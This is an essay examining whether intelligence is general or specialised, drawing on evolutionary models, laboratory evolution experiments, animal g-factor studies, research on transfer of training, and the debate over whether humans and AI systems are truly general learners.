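Levins also distinguished environments by their grain. In a fine-grained environment, each individual meets many patches of both kinds during its life, while in a coarse-grained one it lives in a single kind. He applied the product to coarse-grained environments as well, because each individual there faces an uncertain future. Donaldson-Matasci, Lachmann and Bergstrom (2008), in *Phenotypic diversity as an adaptation to environmental uncertainty*, instead ask whether a change affects the whole population at once, as a drought does. If siblings scatter into different patches, some prosper while others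 fail, so the family's total stays close to the ordinary average even though each sibling lives in only one patch.

The result also depends on how strong the trade-off is between the two conditions. A dry-year specialist would have factors of 0.5 and 1.5, so the point halfway between the two specialists is 1.0 in both conditions. A generalist can do better than this if the trade-off is weak, but does worse if it is strong. Levins expected the trade-off to be weak when the two conditions differ little compared with the range that one individual can tolerate.

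| Generalist's factor in both conditions | Wet and dry patches mixed in space | Wet and dry years alternating |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1.0 | Generalist beats specialist | Generalist beats specialist |
| Between 0.87 and 1.0 | Specialist beats generalist | Generalist beats specialist |
| Below 0.87 | Specialist beats generalist | Specialist beats generalist |

An insect can also cope with alternating years by having half its offspring develop into wet-year specialists and half into dry-year specialists. The family's factor is then 1.0 every year, which beats both the pure specialist and any generalist below 1.0. Biologists call this bet-hedging, and it makes the genotype a generalist even though each individual is a specialist. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues illustrate it with frogs that lay eggs in temporary ponds. Tadpoles that take longer to become frogs grow larger, but the pond may dry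 up first. In their model, the best strategy under some mixtures of wet and dry years is to produce some tadpoles that become frogs at 34 days and others that do so at 48.

Levins checked his conclusions with a model in which each population has a fixed total fitness to divide among conditions, and fitness assigned to one condition doesn't help it survive in another. Goldfeder and colleagues make the same assumption in their argument about finite energy. In Levins's model, their conclusion is right for fine-grained variation in space, where the best strategy is to put all the fitness into the most common condition. But a fixed total doesn't by itself favour specialists. If conditions vary over time, the best strategy is to divide the total in proportion to how often each condition occurs, because zero fitness in any one of them means extinction.

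Levins found that uncertain environments broaden the range of conditions a species can cope with, while diverse but predictable ones lead to specialisation. He trusted this result because models with different simplifications agreed on it, writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". But he assumed the trade-offs, and experiments are needed to test whether real organisms face them.

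### Evolving generalists in the laboratory

Fasanello, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Fluctuating selection facilitates the discovery of broadly effective but difficult to reach*, divided 448 lineages of brewer's yeast among 14 treatments. Half the lineages faced salt and half faced copper, in doses set as a percentage of what kills unevolved yeast. Some lived at a constant 0%, 40% or 80%, while others had doses that changed every day, for example between 0% and 80%. After 50 days, or about 500 generations, the researchers drew a line between the average fitness of yeast that evolved at a constant 0% and at a constant 80%. A lineage from a changing environment that fell below this line had lost fitness by being a generalist.

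In both salt and copper, most lineages fell significantly below the line. In salt, 58 of 105 were below it, 30 were indistinguishable from it, and 17 (16%) were above it. In copper, 46 of 88 were below it, 34 were indistinguishable from it, and 8 (9%) were above it. Fasanello and colleagues report that some of these rare generalists could outcompete specialists even in the specialists' own conditions. Levins's point about similarity also held up. When yeast kept at a constant 40% were compared with yeast kept at a constant 80%, the group that did better at one of those doses also did better at the other. When yeast kept at 0% were compared with yeast kept at 80%, each group did better at its own dose.

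The copper results also show that generalists can fall behind even when the two conditions don't directly conflict. Yeast that adapted to life without copper often improved at 80% copper too, so its new mutations did no harm there. The lineages that alternated still ended up below the line on average, probably because they had spent less time adapting to each condition and had not caught up.

An experiment on the wheat curl mite, a crop pest, tested generalists in environments they had never met. Skoracka, Laska and colleagues (2022), in *Effective specialist or jack of all trades?*, took mites from wheat and kept ten lines on wheat, ten on barley and ten alternating between the two every three generations. They then put females from each line on a fresh plant and counted the mites two weeks later. They tested brome only after 45 generations and rye only after 60, and none of the lines had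 lived on either. The table converts the reported differences in growth rate into ratios, so a figure of 2 means that the alternating lines multiplied twice as much as the lines kept on a single plant.

| Test plant | Alternating lines against barley-only lines | Alternating lines against wheat-only lines |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | No significant difference | 0.54 after 45 generations, 0.58 after 60 |
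| Barley | No significant difference after 45 generations, 0.76 after 60 | 2.0 after 45 generations, 1.8 after 60 |
| Brome (new to all) | 2.4 | 24 |
| Rye (new to all) | 1.9 | 1.4 |

The alternating mites did worse than specialists on wheat, and eventually on barley, but better than both kinds of specialist on both new plants. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing generality in the sense of coping with a new environment. Skoracka and colleagues couldn't tell whether the mites had evolved an all-purpose way of dealing with plant defences or separate adaptations that happened to help. The new plants were also grasses, so the result doesn't show that these mites would do well on other kinds of plant.

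Legros and Koella (2010), in *Experimental evolution of specialization by a microsporidian parasite*, found a similar cost in a single-celled parasite of mosquitoes. They raised it for 13 generations on one of four inbred mosquito lines, on a mixture of all four, or on the four in turn. The specialists, raised on one line, infected 73.7% of larvae from that line and 53.5% from the others, an average of 58.5% over all four lines. The generalists infected about 63.5%, whether they came from the mixture or the alternating sequence, but their overall advantage narrowly missed statistical significance. The number of spores the parasites produced once inside a mosquito did not differ. Legros and Koella couldn't store the original parasite for comparison, so they don't know whether specialists had improved on their own line, got worse on the others, or both.

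The evidence from bacteria is weaker. Lambros, Pechuan-Jorge and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Adaptive Strategies Under Temperature Fluctuations in a Laboratory Evolution Experiment*, moved 24 populations of *Escherichia coli* between 15°C and 43°C. For 16 populations the temperature changed whenever the culture had grown to a set density, and for the other eight it changed at random. The researchers called a strain a generalist if it grew significantly faster than its ancestor at both temperatures. Generalists were more common under the regular changes, but the p-value was 0.054, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The abstract adds that random changes favoured specialists, but the test for that gave a p-value of 0.67, which is no evidence for the claim. Regularity may not be the cause of the first result, because the cultures with regular changes had to grow at each temperature before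 the next change came, while the others only had to survive. The experiment also had no populations kept at a constant temperature, so it can't measure what a generalist gives up.

Two of the regularly switched strains had adapted to the temperature cycle itself, a possibility that Levins's model leaves out. They grew at least as well as their ancestor at 15°C if they had just been at 43°C, but worse if they had already been living at 15°C. An agent that copes with a changing environment may likewise depend on the changes following a regular pattern, and fail when that pattern breaks.

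Outside the laboratory, the link between variety and breadth is harder to find. *Is dietary or microhabitat specialization associated with environmental heterogeneity in horned lizards* (Refsnider, Carter and colleagues, 2019) compared lizards at two elevations on a mountain in Utah. The lower site had a greater variety of prey, but the lizards at the upper site had the less specialised diet. Ants made up at least 94% of what lizards ate at both sites. With only two sites and 28 stomach samples, the study can't refute Levins, but it does show that species don't always become as varied as their surroundings.

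### Why the cost is hard to find

To support their case, Goldfeder and colleagues cite a review by Forister, Dyer and colleagues (2012) as stating that a generalist carries traits suited to various environments but never the ideal combination for any one. *Revisiting the evolution of ecological specialization, with emphasis on insect–plant interactions* includes this sentence, but as a description of what earlier models had assumed, and its next paragraph reports that the evidence mostly fails to support the assumption. When researchers raise sibling insects on different plants, a family's performance on one plant nearly always either rises with its performance on the other or shows no clear relationship to it. Some families are simply more vigorous. Forister and colleagues add that Futuyma and Moreno, whose 1988 review Goldfeder and colleagues also cite, had already suggested that trade-offs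 in performance between environments might be uncommon.

This doesn't prove that there is no trade-off. Visher and Boots point out that laboratories usually provide plenty of food, which can hide a weakness that would matter in the wild, and that a trade-off may show up in a trait nobody measured. Forister and colleagues note that a few genes that help an insect on one plant but harm it on another could prevent it from excelling on both, yet be very hard to detect among the other differences between families.

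Trade-offs between environments can also take time to appear. An unfit person who starts training will probably get better at both sprinting and long-distance running, while an Olympic sprinter can't train for the marathon without losing speed. Visher and Boots describe this limit as a Pareto front, the set of best possible combinations, where any gain in one environment requires a loss in another. Populations still far from the front can improve in both. Visher and Boots cite experiments in which bacterial generalists at first adapted to several foods as fast as specialists did, then fell behind. The mites fit this pattern, since their disadvantage on barley appeared only between the 45th and 60th generations.

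Evolution can also remove some trade-offs. Hardy, Kaczvinsky and colleagues (2020), in *What We Don't Know About Diet-Breadth Evolution in Herbivorous Insects*, describe insects that feed on milkweed, a poisonous plant. Mutations that protect one of the insects' proteins from the poison can interfere with its normal function. In some of these insects, the gene for that protein has been duplicated, so the copies can take on different functions. Other trade-offs are physical and harder to remove. A soapberry bug's beak has only one length, and a shorter beak helps the bug feed on some plants but makes it worse at feeding on others.

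### Other reasons why specialists persist

Most of the half a million known species of plant-eating insects use only a few plants, so if direct trade-offs are often weak, something else must be keeping them specialised. Biologists have proposed several explanations:

- **Weaker selection.** A gene that matters only on barley gets no help from selection while the population lives on wheat. Harmful mutations in it can build up, and useful ones spread slowly.
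- **Choice of habitat.** If a mutation helps on one plant and makes no difference on others, insects that prefer the first plant gain from it. Specialists can then evolve without generalists paying any penalty.
- **Limited attention.** An insect with a small nervous system may choose faster and better among few plants than among many. Forister and colleagues cite experiments in which specialists made quicker decisions about plants and laid their eggs in better places.
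- **Other species and mates.** Competitors may already occupy the other plants, and members of a rare species find each other more easily if they all gather on one kind.

Hardy and colleagues reviewed a longer list of explanations and found that few had much direct support in plant-eating insects. They found no evidence that generalists adapt too slowly to new plants, and some evidence against it. The explanation may also change over time. Visher and Boots describe a long-running experiment in which *E. coli* lost the ability to use other foods soon after adapting to a new one, as expected from a direct trade-off. A later study of the same populations found that those with high mutation rates had lost more of this ability than the rest, but only after 50,000 generations, which suggests that damage accumulated slowly.

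The abundance of specialists is therefore poor evidence that breadth must reduce peak performance. Goldfeder and colleagues make a better-supported claim, that improvement in one niche *often* reduces performance elsewhere, which agrees with the average results for yeast, mites and mosquito parasites. But the yeast that beat the specialists shows that this doesn't always happen.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

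An AI model of fixed size has limited capacity, as an insect's nervous system does, and a developer with a fixed budget must decide what to train it on. Levins's two averages also apply to artificial agents. A company that adds up the profits from thousands of separate jobs can accept poor results on a few, and if it knows what each job requires, it can send each one to a suitable specialist. But if a household robot causes a fire in one kitchen, making excellent coffee in nine others doesn't make up for it. The robot needs to be at least adequate in every kitchen, even if this makes the coffee slightly worse.

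Some of the biological explanations don't apply to AI models. A stored model doesn't need to find a mate, and it doesn't lose an unused skill through random mutation, though further training may overwrite the skill. If developers can pay for the extra computing, they can also enlarge a model when two skills compete for capacity, much as gene duplication gives an insect a second copy of a gene.

The biggest difference between the organisms in these models and an AI agent is that the agent may be able to learn. Levins's model gives organisms a fixed fitness in each condition, and Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues assume that each individual's type is fixed once it has developed. An agent that can tell a wet year from a dry one and change its behaviour isn't restricted to the choices in the table. If it could match whichever specialist suited the year, its growth factor would be 1.5 every year.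 Even if noticing the change and relearning what to do reduced that factor by a fifth, to 1.2, the agent would still do better than the bet-hedger and both specialists. Many animals also learn in this way to some extent. For a learning agent, the disadvantages of generality therefore include the time and experience it needs to adapt after each change, which experiments on organisms with fixed traits can't measure.

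## Are animals' mental abilities general or tied to their way of life?

An animal that learns can still be a specialist if it learns only the kinds of things its ancestors needed to know. For example, a bird that hides seeds in autumn must remember in winter where it put them. Comparative psychologists, who compare the minds of different species, have two broad explanations for such abilities. One is that natural selection produces a separate ability for each problem a species keeps meeting, so the bird may have an excellent memory for hiding places and an ordinary memory for everything else. The other is that animals share a general capacity for learning and solving problems, which this bird applies to finding seeds.

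Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, reviewed the evidence for both accounts and concluded that vertebrate minds are a mixture of general and specialised abilities. The spatial memory of food-storing birds, for example, typically doesn't help them with other kinds of problem. Animals readily learn to connect a taste, but not a sound, with later nausea, which is a sensible inductive bias for animals that might eat poison. Some behaviour that looks clever hardly involves learning. A digger wasp that is interrupted while measuring a hole for its larva starts the whole sequence again.

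The case for a shared capacity is that conditions change. An inborn solution is fast and reliable while the problem stays the same across generations, but it doesn't help with a problem that no ancestor met. A purely general learner, though, might be too slow to escape a hawk because it would first have to work out what to pay attention to. Burkart and colleagues suggest that evolution can solve this by guiding a general learner, for example by giving young animals a strong interest in whatever their mothers are handling. They also warn that a well-practised skill can look inborn. Chimpanzees from tool-using communities automatically see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically indistinguishable chimpanzees from other communities don't.

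### How researchers extract a g factor

Much of the evidence for a shared capacity comes from giving many individuals the same set of tasks, a method that psychologists developed for people. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even if one tests memory and the other arithmetic. The g factor (g for "general") summarises this tendency in a single number for each person. The simplest model is

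$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j\, g_i + e_{ij}$$

- x<sub>ij</sub> is the score of individual i on task j, rescaled so that every task has the same average and spread.
- g<sub>i</sub> is the individual's position on the general factor.
- λ<sub>j</sub> is the task's loading, which is the correlation between scores on that task and g.
- e<sub>ij</sub> is everything else that affects the score, including luck and skills that only this task needs.

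Researchers observe only the scores, so they look for the loadings that best reproduce the correlations between tasks. For example, two tasks with loadings of 0.6 and 0.5 should correlate at 0.3. The square of a task's loading is the share of the variation in that task that g accounts for. The average of these squares across tasks is the "variance explained", which is usually about 40% in human test batteries.

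Many animal researchers use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between individuals. The percentage of variance this main component explains is easy to misread because it depends on the number of tasks as well as on how closely they are related. If there are k tasks and every pair has a correlation of r, the component explains (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the variance. Five unrelated tasks therefore give 20%, and five tasks with correlations of 0.25 give 40%. A battery of 12 tasks, about the size of a human intelligence test, needs correlations of about 0.35 to reach 40%. An animal study with few tasks can thus match the human percentage even though its tasks are less closely related.

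### What the animal test batteries show

Mice give the most consistent results. The standard battery has five tasks, in which a mouse learns to fear a signal, avoid something unpleasant, get through a maze, tell odours apart and find its way in a pool of water. In most of the mouse studies that Burkart and colleagues list, a general factor (g) explains between 23% and 44% of the variance. It explained 38% in a study of 241 mice, which implies correlations of a little over 0.2 between tasks. The same research group had earlier tested 43 mice to see whether g was merely fitness or calmness. It was unrelated to general activity, physical characteristics or direct measures of fear, although mice with higher g explored more. One clear failure to find g came from a study of 60 mice, in which the main factor across six learning tasks and three control tasks explained only 19.4% of the variance.

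Amici, Barney and colleagues (2012) object in *A Modular Mind?* that the mouse tasks are basically all spatial, so scores on them would be expected to correlate. The claim about the tasks is too strong, because some involve odours and fear, but navigation does make up a good part of the battery.

In *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009) gave a more varied set of 11 tasks to 22 cotton-top tamarins, which are small South American monkeys. In one task, the experimenter put food behind the same barrier five times and then, in full view, behind another, and the monkey had to resist going back to the old place. This task had the highest loading on g (0.54), and grabbing a swinging raisin had the lowest (0.25). All 11 loadings were positive, but the average of their squares shows that g explains only about 13% of the variance. Tamarins therefore seem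 to have a weak general factor.

Whether g appears in pigeons depends on which tasks the researchers include. In *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) tested 22 birds on up to four tasks: learning which pictures went together, choosing between two colours when the rewarded one kept changing, remembering a colour for a few seconds, and pecking quickly at a lit circle. With all four tasks included, two components explained 36% and 32% of the variance, and neither resembled g. They then left out the reaction-time task because they couldn't separate the time a pigeon took to decide from the time it took to move. The main component now explained 44% or 45% of the variance, depending on the stage of training, and every measure loaded positively on it. They call this component g-like, which seems generous because two of the four remaining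 measures came from the same memory task and the picture task had a loading of 0.25 at most. The main component would also have explained 25% of the variance even if the four measures were unrelated.

Whether a study finds g can depend on which tasks it uses. In *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* (2018), van Horik, Langley and colleagues raised pheasant chicks under identical conditions and gave 31 of them nine tasks. These included two versions of one colour problem, one with green and blue and the other with yellow and pink. Individual chicks were not very consistent, even between similar tasks, so a small change to a task could move a chick up or down the ranking. The nine tasks together produced no significant general factor. The researchers then tried all 84 possible sets of six tasks, and 14 produced one, explaining 28% to 35% of the variance.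 A team that had used only one of those 14 sets could have reported that pheasants have g. About four of the 84 would pass a 5% test by chance, and the 14 results are far from independent because the sets share most of their tasks.

*Individual consistency in the learning abilities of honey bees* (Finke, Scheiner and colleagues, 2023) compared pairs of tasks instead of extracting a factor. Each bee learned that stimulus A brought sugar and B did not, and then the experimenters reversed the rule. The bee also faced a harder problem, negative patterning, in which C and D each brought sugar alone but not together. A bee can't solve this by adding up what it knows about C and D. The table gives the correlation between bees' results on the two tasks in each pair, with the number of bees in brackets.

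| Experiment | Original rule and negative patterning | Reversed rule and negative patterning |
|---|---|---|
| Colours, free-flying bees | 0.42 (33) | 0.25 (27) |
| Odours, free-flying bees | 0.46 (22) | 0.19 (20) |
| Colours, harnessed bees | 0.18 (140) | 0.18 (61) |
| Odours, harnessed bees | 0.33 (89) | 0.15 (42) |

All the correlations with the original rule are statistically significant, and none with the reversed rule are. Finke and colleagues suggest that bees may specialise, some in reversing a rule and others in handling combinations, but these results don't establish that. In the experiment with colours and harnessed bees, the two correlations are equal, and one is significant only because its sample is larger. The results for the reversed rule also exclude every bee that failed to learn the original one, so the remaining bees differ less from one another. An earlier study by the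 same group is better evidence for separate abilities, because it found no clear link between how well a bee learned colours and how well it learned odours.

### Are some species better at everything?

Researchers have also looked for a general factor in the differences between species. Burkart and colleagues describe an analysis that pooled published experiments on 24 groups of primates and found that a single factor correctly predicted 85% of the rankings. In another analysis, of 62 primate species, one factor explained 65% of the variance in reports of innovation, tool use, social learning, deception and getting at hidden food. Species that scored higher on these factors also tended to have larger brains.

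Amici and colleagues reached a different result with data on individual animals. They analysed the scores of 99 apes and monkeys from seven species on 17 tasks of four kinds: holding back an impulse, remembering where food was, following food as cups changed places, and pulling the cloth or string that had food attached. Differences in how well species did overall accounted for 17% of the variance, and another 17% came from species being better at one kind of task than at another. Spider monkeys were the best at choosing the right cloth or string, orangutans were best at holding back, and the great apes did not outperform the monkeys overall. Differences between individuals of the same species accounted for less than 4%.

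The remaining 66% was unexplained, which isn't surprising, since several tasks gave each animal only one to three attempts. With so much unexplained, the study could easily have missed a g factor within each species. Different people had also tested different species, but they were probably not the main cause of the specialised differences. When Amici and colleagues reanalysed only the three monkey species, all tested by one person, the figure for those differences was 13%. Their explanations for the differences are less secure. They link the orangutans' self-control to a solitary life with little direct competition for food, and the spider monkeys' success to the way their groups split up and rejoin. Both ideas are plausible, but a species has so many habits that at least one will nearly always seem to fit the results.

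### Why g doesn't measure breadth

The g factor describes how individuals of one species differ on the tasks that someone chose to give them, not how wide a range of problems the species can solve. Suppose a company has 50 identical drinks machines on an unreliable electricity supply. The machines that get enough power make coffee, tea and soup quickly, and the others make all three slowly. Their scores would yield a very strong g factor, even though they can make only three drinks. By contrast, 50 cooks who can all make any dish equally well would have no g factor, because there would be no differences between them to summarise.

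Banerjee and colleagues similarly argue that a general factor is compatible with a mind made of specialised modules, because some property of the whole brain could make all of an individual's modules work better or worse. In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) call general intelligence "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait". In *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, Arden and Zietsch (2017) also have doubts about ranking species by cognitive ability. A general factor could also arise without a common cause, if initially independent abilities help one another develop as the individual grows up.

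There is reason to think that in mice g reflects a real shared process. Burkart and colleagues report that training a mouse's working memory raised its g, and that g predicted success on reasoning problems outside the standard battery. But such a process may still serve only a narrow set of abilities. Finding no g does not show how broad an animal's abilities are either. The pheasant chicks' scores on the nine tasks showed no general factor, but as a group the chicks improved on all seven tasks they could practise, which involved colours, places and getting at covered food.

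In *Domains of generality*, Buskell and Halina (2017) object that Burkart and colleagues use "general intelligence" in several senses. It can mean responding flexibly to different conditions, having a mind that isn't divided into modules, depending on learning, being able to reason, or having something like beliefs. Flexibility is common, and even sea moss, a simple colonial animal, has some. Reasoning from beliefs is much rarer and would need a different evolutionary explanation. The objection is fair because, although Burkart and colleagues distinguish the statistical factor from the broader ability and ask for tests of whether the two coincide, the broader ability itself combines several traits that may not occur together.

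### Coping with new habitats

A more direct way to study breadth is to see how a species manages in places where it did not evolve. According to the cognitive buffer hypothesis, large brains help animals survive new or unpredictable conditions by letting them invent new behaviour. Burkart and colleagues cite studies of birds that offer some support. Species that innovate more often, for example by trying new foods, tend to have larger brains and to be more successful at colonising new areas.

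These are correlations between species, so they don't show that inventiveness caused the success. A bird that has settled somewhere new has more chances to try unfamiliar food, and a broad diet could make a species both more inventive and more likely to establish itself in a new place. Buskell and Halina also cite experiments on grackles and New Caledonian crows in which flexible behaviour was unrelated to innovation, problem-solving or brain size. Still, this kind of evidence is relevant to generality in a way that g is not, because it concerns how animals perform in environments their ancestors never met.

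### A human brain in an octopus's body

Chollet's thought experiment puts an agent in a new environment by giving it a new body. He expected the newborn human brain to fail to control its octopus limbs and soon die, and he suggested that the brain's inborn specialisation may extend to social behaviour, language and common sense. (Octopuses may be less specialised than he thought, since Buskell and Halina note that they solve problems, recognise individuals and may imitate one another.)

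The early death would prove little, since a human newborn in its own body also dies within days if nobody feeds it. A fairer test would keep the creature alive for several years and compare its progress with that of a child, who takes about a year to learn to walk. Nobody can run that experiment, so we don't know whether the brain's movement system could adapt.

In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky argues that even if a human brain failed to control an octopus's body, this would tell us little about human reasoning. Every human ancestor had a human body, so natural selection did not prepare the brain for any other. The part of the brain that controls movement might therefore be unable to control eight arms, while the rest could still work out how the arms behave. If people controlled an octopus-like robot from a console, he would expect them to succeed through deliberate learning, even though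 the movement system alone would fail. People already drive cars and fly aeroplanes, which none of their evolutionary ancestors did.

This is a good reply to the claim that a specialised movement system makes the whole mind specialised. It would be a similar mistake to conclude from a bird's memory for hidden seeds that the bird can't learn anything else. But the console makes the task easier by letting a person control eight arms with two hands and a pair of eyes, and somebody has to design it first. A person with a narrow movement system can reason about an unfamiliar body, but may need equipment that other people have built to act through it.

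## How much of human breadth comes from practice, culture and tools?

Someone who steers an eight-armed robot from a console needs practice, and the engineers who built the console relied on knowledge that others had collected over centuries. Either could change our view of how general people are. If practising one skill made people better at most others, a single well-chosen course of training might produce a general agent. If human breadth comes mainly from what earlier generations left behind, an individual brain may be much less general than human achievements suggest.

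### Does learning one skill improve another?

Transfer is the effect that learning one task has on performance in another. It is positive when it helps and negative when it hinders. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) distinguishes near transfer, between closely related skills, from far transfer, between skills with little in common. Knowing how to cook spaghetti Bolognese makes it easier to cook chicken pasta, which is near transfer. An example of far transfer would be a child getting better at mathematics by learning Latin.

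In 1901, the American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested transfer by training people to estimate areas. Their volunteers guessed the areas of various shapes, practised on rectangles while learning the true area after each guess, and then tried the first set again. For all but one of them, practice helped more with shapes similar to the practice rectangles than with different ones. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task improves another only if the two share elements, such as a remembered standard of size or a habit of correcting for guessing too low. Sala, Aksayli and colleagues explain in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* that this common-elements theory predicts frequent near transfer and rare far transfer.

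Chess shows how specific the results of practice can be. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) let a master, a strong amateur and a beginner look at a chess position for five seconds, then asked them to rebuild it from memory. With positions from the middle of real games, which had 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon placed the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players remembered fewer pieces than the beginner had from real games.

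Chase and Simon attribute the master's advantage to chunks, familiar groups of pieces that a player remembers as one item. Short-term memory holds only about five items, so a master who recalls 20 pieces must be storing four or five in each. An expert knows tens of thousands of these chunks, but they don't help with remembering a shopping list. The experiment tested only three players, each on just a few random positions. Later studies found that strong players usually remember a little more than weak ones even from random boards, though the difference is much smaller than with real positions.

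Chess players also score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of cognitive ability. Playing chess may raise their ability, or people with higher ability may be more likely to take up chess and keep playing. To find out, Sala and Gobet pooled experiments in which children had lessons in chess or music, or did exercises for working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it). The children then took tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and other abilities. The table gives the average gain over a control group, in standard deviations. A passive control group carries on as usual, while an active one does some other new activity, to account for gains that come from the excitement of novelty or from expecting to improve.

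| Training | All control groups | Passive control groups | Active control groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 | – | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

An effect of 0.34 would put the average chess pupil above about 63% of the children who had no lessons, while an effect of 0.03 would put the average music pupil above 51%. Most of the benefit therefore disappears when the other children also get a new activity. Working-memory exercises improved performance on other memory tasks by 0.44, even against active controls, but this is near transfer, meaning the tasks were similar to those practised.

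In 2019 Sala and colleagues extended the analysis to adults, older people and video games. They concluded that far transfer is zero after correction for placebo effects and publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, and they called its absence "an invariant of human cognition". That claim is stronger than their method allows. When their corrected estimates gave no clear evidence of an effect, their general rule was to use the estimate nearest to zero, which makes the results look more alike than they are. The chess figure also depends on only nine studies, three of them with active controls. But a simpler pooling of the working-memory studies that had active controls, without that rule, gives a far-transfer effect of 0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.07), so any real effect is small.

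Some researchers still think that particular kinds of training are exceptions. *Near and far transfer*, a reanalysis of Sala and Gobet's later music study, found a significant benefit from music lessons. It objects that Sala and Gobet left out near-transfer results for the music pupils but kept them for the active control groups. In *The asymmetry of working memory training transfer*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared span tasks, in which people recall a list after a short delay, with updating tasks, in which they keep revising what they hold in mind as new items arrive. Updating exercises had an effect of 0.12 on abilities other than working memory, and span exercises had an effect of 0.008. However, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.076), and Fu and colleagues included studies without active controls. Sala and colleagues had also found an effect of 0.12 for working-memory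 training, but it fell to 0.03 when they restricted the comparison to active controls.

So people don't become broad by practising one thing. Someone who wants to be both a plumber and a pianist has to learn both. But this finding is about skills people already have, not their ability to learn new ones. The experimenters tested the children on reasoning or reading soon after the chess lessons, and didn't then teach them an unfamiliar subject and measure how quickly they learned it. Thorndike and Woodworth wrote in 1901 that practice at one task might not improve people's performance at another, yet might help them improve at that second task faster.

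The common-elements theory also allows for skills that transfer widely because many tasks use them. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of two people who have moved to a new town. Alice memorises the route to each place she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her own routes, but Beth can find her way anywhere in town and plan around rush hour. Map-reading works in every town that has a map, and reading and arithmetic are useful in even more places. Experiments with chess lessons reveal little about the value of such skills, because both groups of children are already learning them at school.

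### Is Magnus Carlsen good at chess?

Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues consider the claim that human intelligence is general because people can specialise in anything, "whether it be medicine, advanced mathematics, plumbing, or playing chess". They accept that people adapt impressively, but deny that this adaptation is general. Their main evidence is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player of all time. They argue that if he is the best that human adaptation can achieve, then people are bad at chess, because programmers can write a far stronger chess program without much difficulty. In their view, we call Carlsen good only because we compare him with other people.

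LeCun thinks people lack the speed and memory to explore a huge tree of possible chess moves and replies, as a computer does. "So we suck at it", The Decoder quotes him as saying. Chase and Simon's account of earlier research fits this explanation. Masters consider no more possible moves than weaker players do, and perhaps fewer. They win because good moves occur to them sooner, through years of learning what positions look like. People therefore play chess by recognising patterns, whereas a conventional chess program wins largely by searching.

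Walking is easy for people but hard for machines, while chess is hard for people but easy for machines. This contrast is known as Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. LeCun says that robots still can't do what any cat can. Goldfeder and colleagues see the paradox as a sign of how specialised humans are.

The paradox is good evidence that our sense of difficulty is unreliable. Walking feels simple because evolution largely equipped us for it, so our skill at it is little evidence of how well we learn. By the same reasoning, chess is a good test of generality, because evolution cannot have prepared us specifically for a game our ancestors never needed to play. Yet an ordinary child can learn the rules in an afternoon and play a sensible game within months. Carlsen's losses to computers show that human learning has a ceiling in tasks that reward fast, exact search, but not that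 people can learn only a few kinds of task.

An agent can be general without matching the best specialist in every field. Requiring it to be the best at everything would come close to the definition of a universal agent. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concedes that people can't match the best chess programs, at least within the time limits of the game, and proposes a different test: "don't ask how much something knows. Ask how much it learns." By this test, people's ability to become surgeons, plumbers and chess players is evidence of generality. The weak transfer between skills strengthens the case, because it means that people learn much of each trade from the beginning rather than extending one old skill to cover them all.

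Goldfeder and colleagues would reply that all these trades lie within the range that evolution prepared us for, and that we overlook the tasks outside it. They mention echolocation, which many animals do far better than people. This is a fair example, although some blind people learn to locate objects from the echoes of their tongue clicks. But to show that the human range is narrow, they would need to estimate how many useful tasks people can't learn to do even moderately well. Neither a few examples of poor performance nor a list of trades that people have mastered can provide that estimate.

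Hassabis told LeCun that it's amazing that humans could have invented chess, and also cited science and the 747. These examples move the discussion from playing to inventing, but also from individuals to societies, because no single person invented science or the 747. If learning a trade takes three years, one person can learn at most 15 trades in a working life of 45 years. A society can practise thousands at once and pass them on, so its breadth may be poor evidence of its members' breadth.

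### Children, apes and a wheel

Researchers can separate the brain's contribution from that of culture by testing people who have not yet learned much. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tests were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities and using a stick to reach something. Others were social, such as copying a demonstrated solution or working out what a person was pointing at.

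On the physical tests, the children and the chimpanzees both succeeded about 68% of the time, and the orangutans about 59%. On the social tests, the children succeeded about 74% of the time, and the two ape species only 33% to 36%. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have specialised social abilities, which develop early and let children take part in a culture and learn from it. On this view, people learn so many different things partly because they are specialised for learning from one another.

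The study supports that view but doesn't establish it. Human experimenters ran the social tests, so only the children were dealing with their own species. A child's brain also has years of growth ahead at that age. When a ten-year-old outperforms every chimpanzee on physical problems, the difference could come from what she has learned from other people, a more mature brain, or both.

Culture can also produce results that none of its members understand. Maxime Derex and colleagues demonstrated this in 2019 with a wheel that rolled down a short sloping track. Participants tried to make the wheel go faster by sliding a weight in or out along each of its four spokes. Weights close to the hub make a wheel easier to turn, and an uneven arrangement can help it start. The experiment had 14 chains of five people. Each person had five tries, then passed their last two arrangements and the speeds to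 the next person in the chain.

Derex and colleagues found that the wheels became faster along the chains, but people at the end of a chain were no better than people at the beginning at predicting which of two wheels would be faster. In another 14 chains, participants could also write down a theory for their successor, but this didn't speed up progress. Most theories covered only one of the two physical effects, and people who inherited such a theory tended to explore that effect and neglect the other.

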